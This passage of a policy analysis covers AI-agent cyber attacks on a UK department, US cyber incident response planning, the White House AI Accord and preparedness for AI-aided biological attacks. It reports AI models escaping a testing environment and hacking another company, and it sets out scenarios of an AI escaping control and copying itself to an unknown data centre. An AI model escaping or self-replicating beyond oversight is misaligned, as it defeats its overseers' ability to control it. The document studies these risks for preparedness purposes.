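The attackers in these cases use AI agents to carry out many steps that a human hacker would otherwise perform by hand. According to the NCSC, the agents work faster than people without such tools, search more exhaustively, learn from failures at once and cost little to run. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency expected AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without changing their aims.

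Attackers are much more likely to succeed when their attempts are easy to repeat. Suppose each attempt to break into an organisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, independently of the others. A group with the patience for 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of getting in, while an equally skilled group that can make 3,000 attempts has about a 95% chance.

The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new. An access key that somebody forgot to cancel might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an agent can now find it in minutes. Defenders can therefore stop most of these attacks with known measures, and the NCSC wrote that good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

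That is encouraging, but the basics are hard to do everywhere. A large department has thousands of systems, some of them old, and an attacker may need only one overlooked system. The number of repairs is also growing. Martin reported that the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said in his 3 November speech that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of an operating system used on many servers, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Every organisation that uses the software then has to install the relevant fixes. The NCSC blamed years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed.

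For now, defenders can easily detect the agents' activity because it is noisy, though the NCSC warned that this might change if attackers began to design for stealth. David Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because nobody can yet rely on autonomous defences.

The reassurance about old weaknesses may not last long either. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a simulated network in which the testers had planted no flaws. The attacks the NCSC described in November mostly relied on cheap models that anyone can download, or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. If cheap models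 catch up with the two that passed the test, attackers may no longer depend on old weaknesses in their victims' systems.

The NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer of their systems to the internet and to install security fixes within hours. Installing fixes that quickly is difficult for a department that makes 2.5 million payments a day. Engineers now have less time to test fixes before installing them, and a faulty update can do as much damage as an attack, as the CrowdStrike outage showed in 2024.

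### The pilots of AI in defence

Defenders can use the same abilities to find weaknesses before an attacker does. The government used frontier models this way in its two pilots, which had helped to fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities by October. The Cabinet Office reported that the pilots had also helped staff to detect possible threats. It planned to extend the programme, partly to reduce risk quickly and partly to prepare for wider use of AI in public sector security.

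In this kind of work, a model typically searches software or settings for anything an attacker might exploit. A specialist then checks whether the weakness is real, and the team that runs the system repairs it. AI makes the search much faster, but the repair still needs people who understand the system, and someone often has to decide to interrupt a service that the public is using.

A thousand fixes is a good result for two pilots, but it is hard to say how much safer they made the government. The weaknesses were "potential", so some may have been impossible to exploit in practice, while a few may have been extremely serious. The benefit also depends on how many such weaknesses the systems had. If there were 1,100, the pilots removed almost all of them, but if there were 50,000, they removed only 2%, which would barely hinder an attacker making thousands of attempts.

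The investigation should be able to establish whether the pilots covered the systems attacked in November. If they did, either the models missed something or nobody fixed what they found in time. If they didn't, that is an argument for extending the programme faster.

### What ministers promised

Burnham ordered an urgent investigation into the cause of the attack. He also asked the DWP to commission an expert review that would draw lessons for the rest of government. He asked the Cabinet Secretary, the most senior civil servant, to arrange a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. Martin found it unclear how the investigation differed from what normally happens after a cyber attack on the government.

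The wider review is worth doing, though ministers already knew much of what it will probably find. In January 2026 the government published a Government Cyber Action Plan for its own systems. Martin (2026), in *British government takes services offline following ‘cyber incident’*, wrote that the government had then called the cyber risk to the public sector "critically high" and admitted that it could not meet its target of securing all government organisations against known vulnerabilities by 2030. In the statement introducing the plan, UK Parliament's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026), ministers cited an attack on Synnovis, a company that runs pathology services for the National Health Service. The attack delayed more than 11,000 appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death.

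Another review will therefore be most useful if it lists specific repairs, with a date and a budget for each. Old computer systems are part of the problem, and departments can't replace them quickly.

The government also pointed to £500 million in the Budget, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The new money is for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. How much it helps a department like the DWP depends on how ministers divide it among these purposes. They also promised to consider whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services, should cover government services too.

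The National Cyber Action Plan, due on 9 December after repeated delays, is mainly about protecting businesses and the wider economy from criminals and hostile states. It may help the companies that supply the DWP. The January plan covers the department's own security, so progress on it would be a better measure of whether another such attack is likely to succeed.

Most of Burnham's announcement on 30 November concerned a different danger, AI systems that improve themselves without human direction. He proposed an international agreement under which AI developers would be open about risks and independent experts would check how the developers manage those risks. The proposal has good arguments behind it, but it would do little in the near term about the attacks the NCSC described, because the attackers can already download the models they use.

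*What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that Narayan also suggested ordinary people might open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience". This is sensible protection against trouble at one bank, if they keep money in both accounts. It would not have helped anyone in the DWP outage, because the banks were working and a second account doesn't let a claimant report a change of rent or start a claim. People who live from one benefit payment to the next also have little to put in a second account.

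### What worked and what failed

The biggest success was that payments continued. If they had stopped for five working days, about 12.5 million payments would have been late, many of them to people with no savings, and the government would have faced a much worse emergency. Whether this was good design or luck depends on how the attack worked. If the department had deliberately kept its payment systems separate from its website, other departments should copy that design. But the attackers may simply not have reached the payment systems, in which case a later attack might.

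The department decided quickly to take services offline, and was probably right to. It could not have known on Thursday night how far the attackers had got, and leaving the systems running would have put the records of millions of people at risk. But the shutdown also caused most of the disruption to the public. Claimants lost online access to Universal Credit for six days, whether or not the attackers got in. A department that could safely isolate one part of its network and keep the rest running would be a less rewarding target.

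Detection is harder to judge because the public doesn't know when the attack began. Staff noticed unusual activity and acted within hours, which is good if the attack had only just begun.

The arrangements for claimants were weaker. The first notice told people to try again later. It would have been more useful to tell them to record each attempt, so that they could ask for a claim to be backdated. The extra telephone staff started on Monday, the fourth day of the outage. The department should have had a simple emergency form ready, hosted separately from its main systems, on which people could at least register the date of a claim. Building one would require no knowledge of AI, and it would be just as useful after a fire or a bad software update.

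The department restored its systems in a reasonable order, starting with staff systems and then Universal Credit, whose claimants depend most on the website. Recovery was still slow for people who relied on the services restored later. Conditions were also favourable, because the department was apparently the only one under attack. It could use the NCSC's specialists without competing for them, and it could find 600 people to answer telephones.

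## The United States' plan for a catastrophic cyber attack

The United States' National Cyber Incident Response Plan covers cyber attacks much worse than the one on the DWP, including attacks that spread across many organisations and put lives at risk. It assigns roles to federal agencies and rates incidents from level 0 (white) to level 5 (black).

The United States' plan for a catastrophic cyber attack is the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which dates from 2016. US officials wrote a first draft in 2009. The Department of Homeland Security finished the plan only after President Obama ordered a review, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Releases Final National Cyber Incident Response Plan*. In 2023 the Biden administration called for an update. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that defends federal networks and helps the owners of critical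 infrastructure, expected to publish it by the end of 2024 (CISA, 2023).

In December 2024, CISA released its *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) as a draft for public comment. The comment period ended on 14 February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump took office. Matthews still called it a draft in November 2026, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, so the 2016 plan is apparently still the official one. The draft is probably a better guide to how agencies would organise themselves today, although CISA has lost staff since writing it.

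### Who does what

Under the draft, CISA helps victims protect and restore their systems. The Justice Department and the FBI find the attackers and disrupt them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence gathers and shares intelligence. The victim, whether a company or a federal agency, runs its own recovery. Each sector of the economy also has a federal agency with expertise in it, such as the Department of Energy for electricity.

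Two groups coordinate the federal response. The Cyber Response Group, run from the White House, sets policy and settles disputes between agencies. For a serious incident, the agencies also form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which plans the operation and works out what people and equipment it needs.

### An attack on a power grid, level by level

The table takes a hypothetical attack on a regional power grid up the scale, using the descriptions of the levels that Matthews gives.

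| Level | Meaning | The attack at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0, white | Unconfirmed or insignificant | Someone logs in to an engineer's account at 3 a.m. from an unfamiliar computer |
| 1, green | Unlikely to have wider consequences | A power company finds malware on office computers, but not on those that control the grid |
| 2, yellow | Could have wider consequences | The intruder has reached the control systems of three power companies |
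| 3, orange | Measurable impact expected on, for example, public safety or the economy | The intruder cuts off power to a city for six hours |
| 4, red | Severe, with significant consequences expected | Blackouts spread across four states and last for days |
| 5, black | Imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives | A whole region has no power, water supplies are failing, and the intruder keeps undoing repairs |

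At levels 0 and 1, the power company handles the problem itself, though it can report the problem to CISA or the FBI. The plan applies from level 2 upward. CISA could then bring together the three companies, their software suppliers and other agencies through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its standing partnership with industry. The FBI would investigate, and the Department of Energy would help warn other power companies.

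A cyber incident counts as "significant" from Level 3 upwards, and the agencies would probably form a coordination group to handle it. The White House can require one, and so can any two agencies in the Cyber Response Group together. The agencies must form one if the Homeland Security Secretary has listed the victim as an infrastructure owner whose failure could be catastrophic for a region. A large power company could well be on that list.

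By level 4, the response might be short of people and money. If so, the Secretary of Homeland Security can declare a significant incident, which opens a special fund for 120 days. The declaration can be renewed. State governors can send in the National Guard, and the armed forces can help if a lead agency asks and the Pentagon agrees, or if the President orders it.

The draft has no special plan for level 5, the black level. More senior people would make the decisions, but they would use the same full set of coordinating groups that any incident at level 3 or above typically gets. This is reasonable, because responders would not have to learn a new system of command during a regional blackout.

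The plan also covers only the computers. A separate federal coordination group, under a different presidential directive, would help people without heat or water. In a long blackout, that group and the one handling the cyber attack would often depend on each other. For example, officials might want to reconnect a hospital first when engineers know that the intruder still controls the substation that serves it. CISA listed common procedures for cyber and other emergencies as unfinished work.

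### What the plan assumes about AI, speed and owners

The draft does not mention AI, but most of the plan would apply whatever tools the attackers used. It defines a cyber incident as any event on a network that endangers computers or the infrastructure they control, so an AI agent's break-in at a power company would qualify even if no one had instructed the agent to do it.

Such an agent would be an awkward case for the FBI, whose role in the plan is to identify and disrupt attackers. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) describes OpenAI's report in July that its models had escaped a testing environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. In a case like that, the company responsible for the intrusion may also employ the engineers who know best how to stop it.

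The bigger problem is that the draft sets no time limit for deciding how severe an incident is. Agencies in the Cyber Response Group decide this by consensus, and the National Security Council decides if they disagree. If this took four hours, and the attackers broke into another power company every half hour, eight more companies would be affected before officials settled on a severity level. CISA and the FBI could start helping the first victims without waiting, so the delay would mainly affect coordination. But a ninth company would need that coordination if all the available specialists were already helping the first eight.

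The draft asks agencies to have procedures for working faster in a crisis, with dedicated leaders, staff and facilities. In December 2024, CISA still listed as future work a process for scoring severity, instructions for setting up the coordination group, training, exercises, and secure tools for communicating during an incident. It isn't clear how much of this the agencies have finished since.

Officials may also struggle to tell whether they are dealing with one incident or several. The plan lets them rate related incidents as a group, so three minor intrusions could together count as a major incident, but only if officials know that the intrusions are related. Matthews lists a day-long Microsoft outage, a nationwide halt to flights, disruption at banks and an incident involving JPMorgan Chase customers' data, all in the period before his November article. US officials had found no evidence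 that the wider series of disruptions was coordinated or malicious. It probably wasn't, but an AI-enabled attack on many companies at once might look much the same in its first hours.

The government needs information from the companies to find the connection, but the plan is voluntary for everyone outside the federal government. CISA sends technical help if the owner asks. It can issue emergency directives to civilian federal agencies, but the plan doesn't let it order a private power company to disconnect a control room, though other laws might give someone that power. CISA acknowledged that no single organisation has complete information during a major incident.

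Companies have reasons to keep intrusions quiet, since reporting one can bring lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity, and they may reasonably hope to fix the problem before anyone notices. Congress passed a law in 2022 to make the owners of critical infrastructure report serious incidents within 72 hours. Poireault (2026) reported in *US* that the rules implementing it were expected soon but that important details were still uncertain. Even when the rules take effect, 72 hours will be a long delay during an attack by AI agents.

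### Fewer staff and a weaker partnership

From 2006, a legal framework called the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council let companies and federal officials discuss weaknesses in infrastructure confidentially. It exempted their meetings from a law that normally requires the government's outside advisers to meet in public. The Department of Homeland Security ended the framework on 13 March 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

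Power companies can still telephone CISA or the FBI during an attack, but they have lost, mainly, a protected place to discuss preparations beforehand. There, one company could admit that it had no way to run its network by hand, and another could explain how it does so. The Small Wars Journal essay suggests that the operator of the Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel pipeline that hackers disrupted in 2021, may not have prepared properly for a manual shutdown and restart.

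The administration's broader aim is to give states and local governments more of the responsibility. A few days after the department ended the framework, Trump signed an executive order, "Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness", which argues that this shift would be more efficient. The old federal system did have inefficiencies. The Congressional Research Service notes that the system's national database of important assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. Some of the partnerships with industry drew little interest, though others grew into active communities.

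Another argument for local preparation is that outside help may be scarce. After a hurricane, crews from unaffected states travel to the damaged ones. The Small Wars Journal essay points out that an AI-enabled attack could hit many regions at once, leaving few crews to spare, so communities should be able to look after themselves for a while. Generators, stored water and trained volunteers would help.

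Local governments are much less suited to the technical side of the response. Power networks cross state lines, and attackers can use the same flaw in every state. Fifty separate teams would each need the same rare specialists and see only part of the attack. Several states had already told federal auditors that they lacked the expertise to model the effects of a failure in complex infrastructure. By March 2026 the administration had not published the policy documents meant to explain how its approach would work, though it was reportedly considering a replacement for the confidential framework.

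CISA itself has fewer people to send. In October 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) described the agency as still recovering from major cuts to its workforce. The administration's 2025 budget proposals would also have shrunk its partnerships with industry. As an invented example of why staff numbers matter, if CISA had 20 response teams, each team spent two weeks with a victim, and 200 organisations needed help at once, the last of them would wait 18 weeks for a team. With 15 teams, the wait would be 26 weeks. Private security firms would take many of the cases, but they would be short of people too.

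The agency has begun to rebuild. In October it published a strategy to 2030, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*, reported that it would spend a year reviewing its capabilities. The following month, the acting director, Nick Andersen, made risky dependencies between different kinds of infrastructure a priority in an internal memo, according to Geller (2026), in *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*. This is sensible because one failure can quickly cause others, as in Britain's blackout scenario.

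A review is overdue. In July CISA admitted that it had "missed" a chance to get ahead of a security incident of its own because it had not written a response plan in advance (Kamal, 2026, *US cyber agency CISA had to build its incident playbook*). An agency that advises others to plan should have had a plan itself, although it deserves some credit for saying publicly that it didn't.

### The White House Accord

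On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, to give the staff responsible for this enough authority, to accept outside evaluation, and to have an independent board committee review progress.

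The Accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies agreed to on 3 December with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting.

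Almost all of this is prevention. The safety team comes closest to emergency response, because it might be the first to notice a model breaking into other people's systems. But none of the five dated commitments requires a company to tell the government about such an incident, show that it can shut a model down, or rehearse doing so. It would help, at very little cost, if each company named a contact whom CISA and the FBI could reach at any hour and who had the authority to switch a model off.

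The auditors may find problems that a company's own staff missed or preferred not to report. However, the company chooses its auditor and, at least for now, writes the minimum standards itself. The auditors also don't have to finish by any set date, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and have no results for many months.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. He argued that the models are too complex for outsiders to inspect easily, that the companies already police themselves well, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA can deal with people who misuse AI, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump also opposes federal legislation on AI, and Congress could not agree on any. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called the agreement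 a start.

Duball also quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thinks that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks. His point about the race is strong, because a company that delays a model over an auditor's warning may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, and a moral obligation does little to counter that pressure. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, was more favourable, calling the Accord a positive step in many ways but noting that it left other questions unanswered.

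The task force could connect the Accord to the cyber plan. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force, and his office also leads on intelligence during a cyber incident. But none of the officials Stan lists as attending the December meeting came from CISA, which would have to help the victims if an AI company's safeguards failed.

### Proposals from 2024

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), published two years before the Accord, examines how well the federal government could detect and respond to AI emergencies. It works through three scenarios: an AI system escapes human control while speeding up AI research, a foreign power steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and users get round a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. In the first scenario, some employees at the AI company see the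 danger coming but don't know whom in government to tell.

They made ten proposals. Officials would regularly interview employees at AI companies, staff a hotline with AI specialists, and place government auditors inside the companies. A dedicated unit would forecast dangerous capabilities and warn of them. The government would also train more experts, write plans for specific AI emergencies, and hold regular drills. It would make sure companies protect model weights, decide which agency is responsible for what, and agree with other countries on warnings and limits.

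Judging by its announcements, the administration has adopted some of these proposals in part and none in full. The Accord's auditors resemble the proposed ones, but Wasil and colleagues wanted the government to send them, like the inspectors who work permanently at nuclear power plants. The task force has the seniority of an emergency unit, but its public work so far has dealt with the companies' safeguards.

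An executive order of June 2026 partly addressed two other proposals. According to the Small Wars Journal essay, the order created a voluntary 30-day government review of new frontier models and a process for identifying the most capable ones, which should improve officials' understanding of the threat. It also put the Treasury in charge of coordinating the search for software vulnerabilities, so at least one responsibility is now clearer. Senator Mark Warner welcomed the order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026).

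The proposals about emergencies have made the least progress. Wasil and colleagues wanted formal plans with triggers, which are specific events that would start a response, and they noted that the government's National Preparedness Report did not include AI risks. The draft cyber plan has triggers, but they depend on the damage an incident is likely to do. If an AI company discovered that its model had copied itself to an unknown data centre, it might have no damage to report yet. Officials could reasonably rate the incident at level 0 or 1, where the company is left to deal with it alone. The simplest remedy would be a rule that any such escape counts as at least level 2, so that CISA and the FBI are involved from the start.

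## Preparing for a biological attack aided by AI

When the DWP came under attack, staff noticed unusual activity and took services offline. A biological attack could go unnoticed for much longer, because the first patients might seem to have flu. Governments have worried about such attacks for decades, but now AI might also help people who could not have carried one out alone.

On 13 October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, gave his annual speech on threats to Britain. His greatest concern about the misuse of AI was that terrorists would use it to develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) reported that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, but that the misuse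 McCallum feared most had not happened yet.

McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, with experts from AISI, the National Crime Agency and the NCSC. Its job is to "separate the bluster from the realities" and give government one assessment in place of competing departmental views. A single assessment matters more for biological threats than for most others, because experts on AI models, diseases and terrorism rarely work in the same place.

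### What the evidence shows

Much of the public evidence comes from tests in which models answer biology questions, and models now do extremely well on these. In April 2026 SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, reported results for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a test of practical virology knowledge. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a study of American biodefence from Harvard's Belfer Center, says the model beat every human expert who had taken the test (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026).

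AISI has also found that models are getting better at answering biology questions. But the models it tested still struggled to complete a genetic design task from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

Long tasks are harder because one early mistake can ruin everything that follows. If a model gets each step of a 20-step task right 95% of the time, it will complete the whole task without a mistake only 36% of the time. At 99% accuracy per step, it would succeed 82% of the time. A fairly small improvement in accuracy on each step could therefore close much of the gap between answering questions and finishing a project.

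Scientists recently used AI to produce novel viruses. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) argues for building several layers of defence before anyone demonstrates an effective weapon. The viruses are good evidence that AI designs can work outside a computer, but weaker evidence of what a terrorist could do, because trained scientists made them in a laboratory.

Users' requests give AI developers another kind of evidence. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their country while asking its model, Claude, for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Hiding a location doesn't prove bad intentions, since a legitimate researcher might do it to get around a ban on using Claude in their country. Five is also a tiny number for a service with so many users. But it includes only the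 cases Anthropic caught, and no company can see what people ask a model they have downloaded and run on their own computers.

### Reasons for doubt

Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity expert at King's College London, thinks states and well-resourced groups are the more immediate concern. She says AI "amplifies expertise that is already there" and does not replace it. Constantin reported that she sees information as only one part of the problem, because know-how, materials, equipment and delivery remain big barriers.

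A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose an attacker has to overcome five barriers, information and Lentzos's other four, and has a 20% chance of overcoming each. The chance of overcoming all five is about 0.03%. If AI raises the chance for information alone to 90%, the overall chance rises to 0.14%, more than four times as high but still very small. If AI also raises the chance for two of the others to 90%, the overall chance rises to nearly 3%. Much of the disagreement among experts is about how many of the barriers AI lowers.

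History mostly supports the doubters. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and trained scientists, but its several attempts to make and use biological weapons failed. The 2001 anthrax letters in the United States killed five people and infected 17 others, but the FBI concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory had sent them.

Designing something dangerous on a computer is much easier than making it. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* mentions an experiment in which a drug-discovery AI, repurposed to find toxic molecules, generated 40,000 of them in six hours. That is alarming, but a list of molecules can't hurt anyone until somebody makes one and finds a way to expose people to it. The article also notes that quite a few scientists think existing safeguards are adequate.

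The first of two good replies to the doubters is that some of the other barriers are falling too. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that the price of made-to-order DNA has dropped from about $4 per base pair (one "letter" of the genetic code) in the early 2000s to $0.10.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point out that the ability to carry out a biological attack and the motivation to do so have rarely gone together. States that could make biological weapons have mostly chosen not to, because they feared disgrace or an outbreak among their own people, and the groups that wanted such weapons mostly couldn't make them. If Lentzos is right, AI chiefly strengthens people who already have the ability and have so far held back. The danger would then come from the occasional expert who doesn't hold back, as in the 2001 anthrax attacks. That danger would grow a great deal if AI also helped groups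 like Aum Shinrikyo gain the ability.

On this evidence, AI probably already helps a trained person, but it is much less clear that it would let an untrained person succeed. Governments shouldn't take too much comfort from that, because models improve within months and government preparations take years.

### Predictions about a first attack

Two days after McCallum's speech, the Belfer Center published a separate study, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. In a pre-mortem, planners imagine that a disaster has already happened and work backwards to its causes. The disaster in this study is a major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack that uses AI.

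The study looks for mistakes that AI developers, model distributors and governments might make at each stage of a model's life, from development onwards. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first AI-aided biological attack may occur, and with two hypothetical scenarios. It notes that developers, in reports on their own models, and the government institutes that assess those models in Britain and the United States now treat such an attack as a credible concern.

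A falsifiable prediction is more useful to a planner than a general warning such as "AI could change the threat", which is compatible with almost anything that happens next. If a prediction specifies how an attack would come about, officials can check whether their plan would work if the prediction were right, and whether it would fail if the prediction were wrong. They should check both, because even very good predictions about an event that has never happened may miss something important.

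Blaming mistakes is also more practical, because governments can do something about a company that releases a model without testing it properly but little about what terrorists want.

### How British plans cover the threat

The National Risk Register lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks separately from natural disease outbreaks. The most relevant natural scenario is a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, or "disease X". It has a 5–25% chance of occurring over five years and could make up to half the population ill, or about 35 million people.

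In June 2026 the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) published its first Health Security Risk Assessment, which gives a worst-case scenario and a response plan for each risk. In one scenario, a new strain of influenza causes symptoms in more than half the population over two years, and 4% of those people, about 1.4 million, need hospital care. Many doctors and nurses would be ill at the same time.

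The assessment groups its hazards under seven themes, such as respiratory infections, insect-borne infections, and environmental hazards, but deliberate attack is not one of them. A hospital manager who relied on it would find a plan for dengue fever reaching London but none for an attack. There is a reasonable case for leaving attacks out of a public document, because a detailed scenario might give someone ideas, but the government should at least make sure that hospital managers get a confidential version that covers them.

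The UK Biological Security Strategy of 2023 is the main plan for both kinds of danger. It covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and attacks, and organises the government's work into understanding, preventing, detecting and responding to threats. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office reported that departments were on track to deliver all the medium-term commitments by 2028. These include the new pandemic strategy, with around £1 billion for health protection, and a £1.83 billion network of National Biosecurity Centres.

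This spending is easy to justify even if AI never helps an attacker. If a disease X pandemic cost the country £100 billion, much less than Covid-19 did, a yearly chance of 1–5.6% would mean an average loss of £1–5.6 billion a year. Measures costing £2.83 billion in total would soon pay for themselves if they prevented a modest part of that loss.

British plans divide the work by cause, with the health department normally leading on a disease outbreak and the Home Office on a terrorist attack. In the first week of an unusual outbreak, nobody may know whether it is natural or deliberate. Ministers can bring both departments together in COBR, but they would need a reason to suspect an attack, and the earliest evidence would reach doctors who have been trained to think of natural causes.

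### Preventing an attack

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues divide defence against biological threats into prevention, detection, attribution, readiness and response (which cover treatment), and resilience (which covers recovery). They call the strategy "deterrence by resilience", reasoning that an attacker is less likely to strike if the country would notice quickly, limit the harm and recover.

The theory is more convincing for states than for terrorists. A government that wants to weaken the United States might give up on a weapon that would achieve little, but a cult that wants to kill people might attack even if it expected to kill hundreds rather than thousands. The measures would still save most of the lives at risk, so they are worth having whether or not they deter anyone.

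On prevention, the study finds that the United States has no comprehensive federal oversight of AI systems that can do biological design. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the closest American equivalent of AISI, can test models only if companies agree. The only mandatory safety requirements are in state laws, so Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to leave those laws in place unless it passes a law at least as protective. They also want mandatory tests before a model's release, and prompt reports to the government when safeguards fail.

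Companies that make DNA to order are another point of control, because they can check what is being ordered and who is ordering it. The study finds that American rules on both checks are patchy. Screening also relies mainly on lists of known dangerous organisms, so it works badly for new ones. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend that companies screen for what a sequence might do, which is sensible but harder than comparing an order with a list.

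None of this would be enough alone. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) argues that even well-built safeguards in commercial AI models are insufficient, because people can use modified open models instead. A workshop report from CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, concludes that governments can't eliminate the risks from biology, so they will have to manage them and accept some insecurity.

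### What a late warning costs

If prevention fails, the outcome depends heavily on how soon anyone notices. Suppose a disease spreads from person to person and the number of cases doubles every three days. If officials find out *d* days late, then:

cases when officials act = cases at the start of the delay × 2^(*d*/3)

If cases double every three days, a nine-day delay turns an outbreak of 50 people into one of 400. Even if nobody is negligent, patients might wait three days before seeing a doctor, a laboratory might take two days to identify the infection, and connecting cases in different cities might take four more. Cutting that last step to one day would halve the total to 200.

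The harm can grow faster than the number of cases. A local team that can trace the contacts of 100 patients has a good chance of stopping an outbreak of 50, but with 400 patients it would miss most of the contacts and the disease would keep spreading.

The formula applies only to diseases that spread between people. Anthrax almost never spreads this way, so the cases from one release don't keep doubling. Delay is still deadly with anthrax, because treatment works much better before someone becomes seriously ill.

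The US wastewater monitoring system looks for traces of disease in sewage and can give four to seven days' warning before a surge of patients, according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues. At the rate of spread in the example, four days' warning would let officials act when there were 60% fewer cases, and seven days' warning when there were 80% fewer.

But the system covers only about 42% of the population, and because it mostly tests for known diseases, it can't detect novel or engineered ones, including the new pathogens that McCallum fears. Congress paid for the system with emergency money during the Covid-19 pandemic and has never given it a permanent budget.

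Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose to fix this by reading all the genetic material in each sample, at every site in the country within five years, so that an unknown organism would stand out. A search that broad will produce false alarms. If 1,000 sites each ran one test a week, and one test in a thousand raised a false alarm, officials would have about 52 to investigate every year. They could manage that with enough staff. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also sensibly recommend that a person review every alarm before anyone makes a serious decision.

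Another American programme, BioWatch, is meant to detect airborne biological attacks in major cities. Mary Ellen Callahan ran the Department of Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction from 2023 to 2025. In The Steady State's *The World Just Became Less Secure*, she writes that the department repeatedly delayed the programme's routine funds because its leadership insisted on reviewing every payment above $100,000. Several cities or regions were reportedly thinking of leaving the programme because they couldn't rely on the money. Callahan was a political appointee of the previous administration, so she is hardly neutral, but Congress could easily check whether the payments were delayed.

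### Finding the attacker and treating the patients

Attribution means working out whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, and who caused it. This matters more for biological attacks than for most other kinds because, as CGSR reports, experts widely expect an attacker to act covertly. A government that can't tell an attack from a natural or accidental outbreak will not look for the attacker, who may then attack again.

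American researchers have shown that they can sometimes trace an engineered organism to the laboratory it came from. But Sherwood-Randall and colleagues found that the government had not turned this research, a programme called FELIX, into a working service. They also found that the White House had lost its dedicated biosecurity staff and that it was unclear whether agencies still practised their joint procedures for a biological incident. The United States completed its withdrawal from the World Health Organization in January 2026, which cut off some of the foreign data that investigators would want.

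Blaming the wrong source for an outbreak could be worse than failing to identify one. If American officials mistook a natural outbreak for a Chinese attack, or a terrorist group encouraged them to think so, the two nuclear powers could end up in a confrontation. The study therefore proposes a dedicated channel for the two countries to talk during a biological crisis. This would cost very little, and China has the same interest in avoiding a mistake.

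Doctors would also need treatments that work. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues found no standing arrangement for coordinating the government with the full range of companies needed to make them, from biotechnology firms to AI developers. They propose a reserve in which biotechnology companies commit laboratories, computing power and factories in advance, as airlines commit aircraft for military emergencies through the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. They also call for prototype vaccines against the most worrying families of viruses, and for hospitals to have contracts for clinical trials ready before a crisis.

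On recovery, the last part of the chain, the study finds that the United States lacks response teams that specialise in biological emergencies, depends on China for important drug ingredients, and has cut the research funding that its biotechnology industry relies on. Callahan adds that a federal centre that trains emergency workers closed for several months in 2025 and trained a third fewer people as a result.

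Many of the study's recommendations need new laws or money from Congress, so the government is unlikely to adopt them all soon. Permanent funding for wastewater monitoring would be a good place to start. The monitoring would be useful against ordinary outbreaks every year, and extending a working system is much easier than restarting one that has closed.

### Whether a pandemic plan is enough

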